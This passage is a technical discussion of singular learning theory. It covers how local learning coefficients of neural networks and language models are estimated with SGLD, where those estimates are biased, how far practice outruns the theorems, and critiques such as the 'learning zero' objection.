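A large fixed network has the same problem, because it can represent the same functions as smaller ones. By the same estimate, a network with room for 1,000 pieces wouldn't need all of them until n reached about 4·10^18. Below that, its own λ overstates how fast the penalty grows with log n.

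## How far does practice go beyond what is proved?

Real data rarely come from the model, and researchers who train networks by gradient descent don't have a Bayesian posterior. They still estimate learning coefficients for such networks, including language models, by perturbing the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises.

### The estimator

Let w\* be the trained parameter. The usual estimate of its local learning coefficient is

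λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w\*)), with β = 1/log n,

where the average is over samples w from the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|²).

At this temperature, the posterior average of nL_n exceeds its value at the optimum by about λ log n, so multiplying the difference by β gives approximately λ. The second term in the exponent is a Gaussian pull towards w\* that keeps the samples nearby. The 2020 ReLU and SiLU estimates had no such term, and their samples probably drifted far from the optimal set. Elliott and colleagues credit the local coefficient to Lau and colleagues (2025).

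The samples usually come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). In its standard form, a step of size ε moves the weights by ε/2 times the gradient of the log density, computed on a batch of data, and adds Gaussian noise with variance ε.

The pull changes the answer. In a direction u where the loss rises by ½hu², the samples are normally distributed, and the direction contributes

½ · h/(h + γ/(nβ))

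to the estimate. This is close to ½ if the curvature h is well above γ/(nβ), and close to zero if it is well below.

λ̂ is the rate at which the complexity penalty grows with log(nβ), with the pull acting as the prior. It therefore describes the volume of near-optimal parameters at one scale, where K is around 1/(nβ), whereas λ is the limit as that scale goes to zero. The two can differ noticeably even in small models. For example, K = w1²w2², whose zero set is a cross, has λ = 1/2 at the centre. With γ = 1 and no noise in the data, the estimator gives 0.36 for 1,000 samples and 0.43 for a million. The shortfall comes from the multiplicity and shrinks only like 1/log n. Raising γ to 100 lowers the million-sample estimate to 0.28.

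The estimator doesn't require K to have a power series. If K is proportional to |b|³, as it is for the narrow ReLU bump, λ̂ approaches the correct value of 1/3 as nβ grows. Deep inside a dead region, λ̂ is zero, which is also correct.

### Rescaling and unfinished training

Rescaling a ReLU network's weights without changing its function leaves the local learning coefficient λ unchanged, but it can change the estimate of λ. This is because the estimator's pull toward the starting weights depends on Euclidean distance, which rescaling changes. For example, take the unit a·max(wx, 0) with inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and truth max(x, 0). Setting a = 1/c and w = c gives the same function for every c > 0, and λ is always 1/2, but the curvature across the curve of optimal weights is h = (c² + 1/c²)/6. With 1,000 samples and a pull of strength γ = 100, the estimate is about 0.16 at c = 1 and 0.48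 at c = 10.

A smaller γ reduces this difference but lets the samples move further from w\*. SGLD has a similar problem because it adds noise of the same size to every weight, regardless of the weight's scale.

An unfinished training run causes a larger error. If w\* isn't a minimum, sampling can reach parameters with lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. With a weak pull toward w\* and a quadratic loss, λ̂ falls by nβ times the difference between the loss at w\* and the loss at the nearby minimum. For a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so a difference of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 72.

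### The assumptions in a typical use

Suppose someone trains a transformer or a ReLU network by gradient descent on real data and reports λ̂ as its learning coefficient. The next table shows how far the theory supports this.

| Assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic log likelihood | Met for a transformer with GELU or SiLU and no expert routing. Repairable for ReLU regression | At β = 1/log n, the volume law is enough if outputs are bounded, the noise is Gaussian and the truth is realizable |
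| Compact parameter set | Repairable | The local coefficient concerns only a small closed ball around w\* |
| Realizable truth or relatively finite variance | Unsupported | Real data are unlikely to come from the model, and a finite sample can't confirm the variance condition |
| w\* is an optimum | Unsupported | Training usually stops before the gradient vanishes, and a local minimum above the global one needs its own variance condition |
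| Bayesian posterior | Met for the estimator if the sampler converges. Unsupported for the training run | SGLD creates its own local posterior, but gradient descent produced w\* |
| Large n | Unsupported | No theorem says how large n must be for a given network |

The analyticity row is the most specific to ReLU, but it isn't the weakest. A transformer with smooth activations still has the problems in the last four rows. The repair for ReLU also depends on realizability, so non-analyticity and unrealizability occur together on real data.

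### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are a natural benchmark because exact formulas give their learning coefficients. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. It also finds that the estimates are invariant under rescaling, as the true coefficient is. This invariance is compatible with the ReLU example, because the pull has little effect when γ is small compared with nβh.

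The benchmark shows that SGLD can work in very high dimensions. But it uses deep linear networks, which have a polynomial loss, and the truth is realizable and an optimal parameter is known exactly. Most of the table's assumptions therefore hold, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how well SGLD works on a ReLU network or a language model.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact learning coefficient of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps grows at most quadratically with the polynomial's degree. The paper applies the algorithm to networks with polynomial activations and repeated weights, and finds that the learning coefficient can decrease as the networks get deeper.

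The algorithm also works on two-dimensional slices of larger polynomial models. A slice usually has a different coefficient from the whole model. For example, a ten-dimensional bowl has λ = 5, while any two-dimensional slice through its lowest point has λ = 1. But an estimator that varies only the slice's two parameters should recover the slice's λ, so slices could provide many test cases.

For ReLU networks, the hand calculations in earlier sections could also be used to test estimators. Two units that share a kink have a local coefficient of 4/3, while the linear formula gives 1. An accurate estimator should distinguish these values. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test.

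### The Hessian rank test

The rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) gives a comparison that doesn't require the exact local coefficient λ. Muta and Imaizumi prove in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that, for an analytic loss, the rank r at a local minimum is at most 2λ. Their proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes |u|² plus a nonnegative function of the remaining coordinates, where u has r components. Dropping the second term can only enlarge the near-optimal volume, so λ is at least the coefficient of |u|² alone, which is r/2.

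The inequality also holds without analyticity if K has continuous second derivatives. Near the minimum, K then has upward curvature of at least some c > 0 in r directions. If we fix the other coordinates, all parameters with K < t lie within √(2t/c) of a single point. The near-optimal volume is therefore at most a constant times t^(r/2), which gives λ ≥ r/2.

Muta and Imaizumi first check the inequality on linear models with known coefficients. In a reduced-rank regression with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units, 10 outputs and a true matrix of rank 1, they choose three optimal parameters with λ = 7, 21/2 and 7. At the third, the Hessian has rank 12, which is below 2λ = 14 because the Hessian doesn't capture terms of order higher than two. For a linear network with three layers of weights, they print λ = ½ at one parameter, but their formula gives 1. The Hessian has rank 2 there, so ½ would contradict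 the theorem.

The ReLU test mentioned earlier and a matching GELU test use networks with three inputs and one output, and the true output is zero. The two shallow networks have 5 and 10 hidden units, and the deep network has layer widths from 3 to 7. At the i-th of the five parameters, the first i − 1 units of the last hidden layer have zero incoming weights and the others have zero outgoing weights. The remaining weights are random.

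The loss is an average over 1,024 Gaussian inputs. SGLD takes 2,500 steps of size 0.0003 with γ = 1 and discards the first 750. With GELU, 2λ̂ is roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, but the comparison is unclear with ReLU.

The Hessian doesn't exist at four of the five parameters, where some units have zero incoming weights, and this is a more specific explanation than the lack of analyticity. Suppose one unit has incoming weights v near zero and another has outgoing weight b near zero. Their interaction adds a term to K that is proportional to b but has different slopes in the directions v and −v, so the mixed second derivatives disagree. Common software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0. If Muta and Imaizumi used this convention, the computed Hessian would have no curvature in v, even though moving v away from zero increases the loss quadratically. Only the first parameter,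 where all outgoing weights are zero, is a fair test of a one-layer ReLU network.

The estimates also have problems, with either activation. For a quadratic loss, 2λ̂ is the sum of h/(h + γ/(nβ)) over the eigenvalues h. Muta and Imaizumi mention this sum as MacKay's effective dimension and note that it never exceeds the rank. So in this case 2λ̂ is a lower bound on the rank, even with perfect sampling, whereas 2λ is an upper bound.

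The sampling also seems too short for flat directions. In the standard form of SGLD, a direction affected only by the pull reaches 53% of its final variance after 2,500 steps of this size. The ReLU result therefore isn't good evidence against the inequality, and the GELU result is only weak evidence that the estimator is accurate.

Muta and Imaizumi also use the inequality to bound the error of a trained parameter, however the training found it. If the truth is realizable and the loss is analytic, then with high probability every w in a ball of radius δ around an optimal parameter has an expected loss of at most

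training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where L, B and C are constants and η is a margin that determines the probability. This covers gradient descent only if it ends inside the ball. The term Cδ² doesn't shrink with n, and even with L = B = 1 and λ = 5, the square-root term falls below 0.1 only after about nine million samples. The proof first obtains the bound with the Hessian rank and then replaces the rank by 2λ, which is at least as large. The bound therefore doesn't show that λ predicts the error of a trained network better than the rank does.

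### Uses on language models

In language models, researchers mostly compare estimates with one another. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies how a transformer learns to use information from its prompt. According to Carroll's summary, this ability emerges in discrete stages, which researchers can identify from the local geometry of the loss without knowledge of the particular model or data.

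Researchers can compare parts of a network using a "refined" coefficient. One version freezes some of the weights and estimates the coefficient over the rest, for example those of a single attention head. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland describes using the refined coefficient to find a new circuit in language models, called the multigram circuit. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task.

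λ̂ is a useful measuring instrument if its changes coincide with independently observed changes in behaviour, or point to a circuit that other experiments confirm. Its absolute value doesn't have to be correct, because an estimate that is always half of λ would reveal the same stages. Such agreement also doesn't validate the absolute value, since nobody knows the true λ of a language model.

Relative comparisons can still mislead, because the error in λ̂ may change during training. In the single ReLU example, rescaling tripled λ̂ without changing the function, so if weights become larger or less balanced during training, λ̂ can rise even if the learning coefficient doesn't. λ̂ can also rise because the loss gets closer to a minimum. Repeating the measurement with several values of γ and nβ, and at different points on the same rescaling orbit, would show how much a change in λ̂ depends on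 these choices.

Some summaries claim much more than is proved. For example, the summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* says that the theory explains why neural networks generalize. For Bayesian prediction under Watanabe's conditions, a small λ implies a small generalization error at large n. Extending this result to trained language models would require the claims in all of the table's unsupported rows to hold, plus a reason why λ should be small for those models and data.

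### The "learning zero" objection

Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives the most detailed criticism of the large-n assumption. He accepts that free energy and the volume of low-loss regions matter for generalization, and that λ̂ is a sound way to measure them at a finite scale. But he objects to treating λ̂ as a property of a singularity. He thinks this is justified mainly for very small models and for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks.

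Vaintrob's example is a tanh network with one Gaussian input, 128 hidden units, no biases and a true output of zero. It has 256 parameters and an exact singularity, which should favor the asymptotic theory. He expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. The coefficients of the higher-degree polynomials are tiny, and a coefficient doesn't affect the posterior until the sample size n is large enough to make it detectable.

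He concludes that λ̂ stays far below λ unless n is astronomically large. He also conjectures that λ̂ grows like the square of log n before levelling off. A sampling experiment agreed with this, though he cautions that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable.

Vaintrob's post *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* originally gave λ = 64, half the number of hidden units. Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, pointed out in the comments that the true value is much lower, and Watanabe made the same correction by email. The exact formula for tanh units gives about 5.7 for a width of 128. This formula assumes bounded inputs, but it probably holds without that assumption because only finitely many terms of the power series matter. Vaintrob conceded the error but maintained that the main problem remains.

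A rough calculation for bounded inputs supports him, although the correction weakens the claim. It assumes that the input and incoming weights are uniform on [−1, 1] and that the outgoing weights have standard normal priors. The output is then a sum of a roughly linear mode, a roughly cubic one, and so on through the odd degrees. With 128 units, the curvatures h of the first three modes are about 12, 0.004 and a few millionths, and each further mode is more than a thousand times weaker than the one before.

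Each mode contributes ½ · h/(h + 1/(nβ)) to the estimate. With a million samples, the first two modes contribute almost ½ each and the third only a little, so λ̂ is about 1.1. An estimate of 5.7 takes about 11 modes, and the eleventh needs more than 10^30 samples to count.

With Gaussian inputs, the higher modes are stronger and the limit is reached with fewer samples, but by a rough bound it still takes at least about 10^8. After the correction, the number of modes needed is about the square root of the width, so for bounded inputs the required n grows exponentially in that square root rather than in the width.

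Gerraty also replied that the effect depends on the activation, since the learning coefficients of linear and ReLU networks can be independent of width. Replacing tanh with ReLU in Vaintrob's example gives the earlier network of 100 ReLU units, but with a different width. This network has only two modes, both strong, so λ̂ is close to the effective exponent of 1 even for small samples. The analytic tanh network is therefore further from its limit here than the ReLU network. But if the ReLU units have biases, there are many more modes, because the kinks can lie anywhere.

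In an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that exact singularities are also fragile, since almost any small change to the loss removes them. For example, a product of two matrices has a singular loss if the target matrix has lower rank than the product allows, so that some of the target's singular values are exactly zero. In trained networks, most singular values instead follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to about i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the first, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero.

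Exact symmetries such as rescaling are an exception, because they don't depend on the data. Vaintrob considers such corrections small, and counting parameters supports this for large networks. A unit with 4,000 incoming and 4,000 outgoing weights loses one effective parameter out of 8,000.

The objection is more about how to interpret λ̂ than about whether it is useful. A practical way to test the interpretation is to vary nβ over several orders of magnitude. If λ̂ stays nearly constant, it is reasonable to call it an exponent over that range. If it keeps rising, as in the tanh example, it describes the near-optimal volume only at the chosen scale.

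### Does the theory predict what gradient descent selects?

The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian posterior can move abruptly between regions of parameter space as the sample size n grows. A region with higher loss but a smaller λ dominates at first, and a more accurate region with a larger λ takes over once n times the difference in loss exceeds log n times the difference in λ. Watanabe expects these transitions when a network learns its incoming weights, but not when those weights are fixed.

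Gradient descent proceeds in training steps, often on a fixed data set, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Elliott and colleagues describe the link between these Bayesian transitions and stages of training as conjectural. They treat Bayesian learning as an idealized model, derive qualitative predictions from it and test them on trained agents. As their agents' regret fell, λ̂ rose, which agrees with the predicted order from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. But other theories of training might predict the same order, and the experiment doesn't test whether the transitions happen where the free energies are equal.

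Dead ReLU units show that stochastic gradient descent and the posterior can give completely different results. If every hidden unit of a one-layer network is dead on all possible inputs, the gradient with respect to its incoming and outgoing weights is zero on every batch. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts only the output bias, however much data there is. The posterior isn't trapped in this way. In the 2020 experiment with five true units, the best constant function has a K of about 0.07 and a local coefficient of ½, compared with 8 for the correct network. Ignoring constant-order terms, the ordinary posterior (β = 1) starts to favour the correct network at about n = 700, where 0.07n equals 7.5 log n.

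This is an extreme case, since networks rarely start with every unit dead, but it shows that a prediction about gradient descent needs an additional argument about which regions training can reach and how long it stays there. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of mathematical problems, includes the related question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. One direct test would be to train many copies of a small network from random starting points and compare how often they end in each region with that region's posterior probability.
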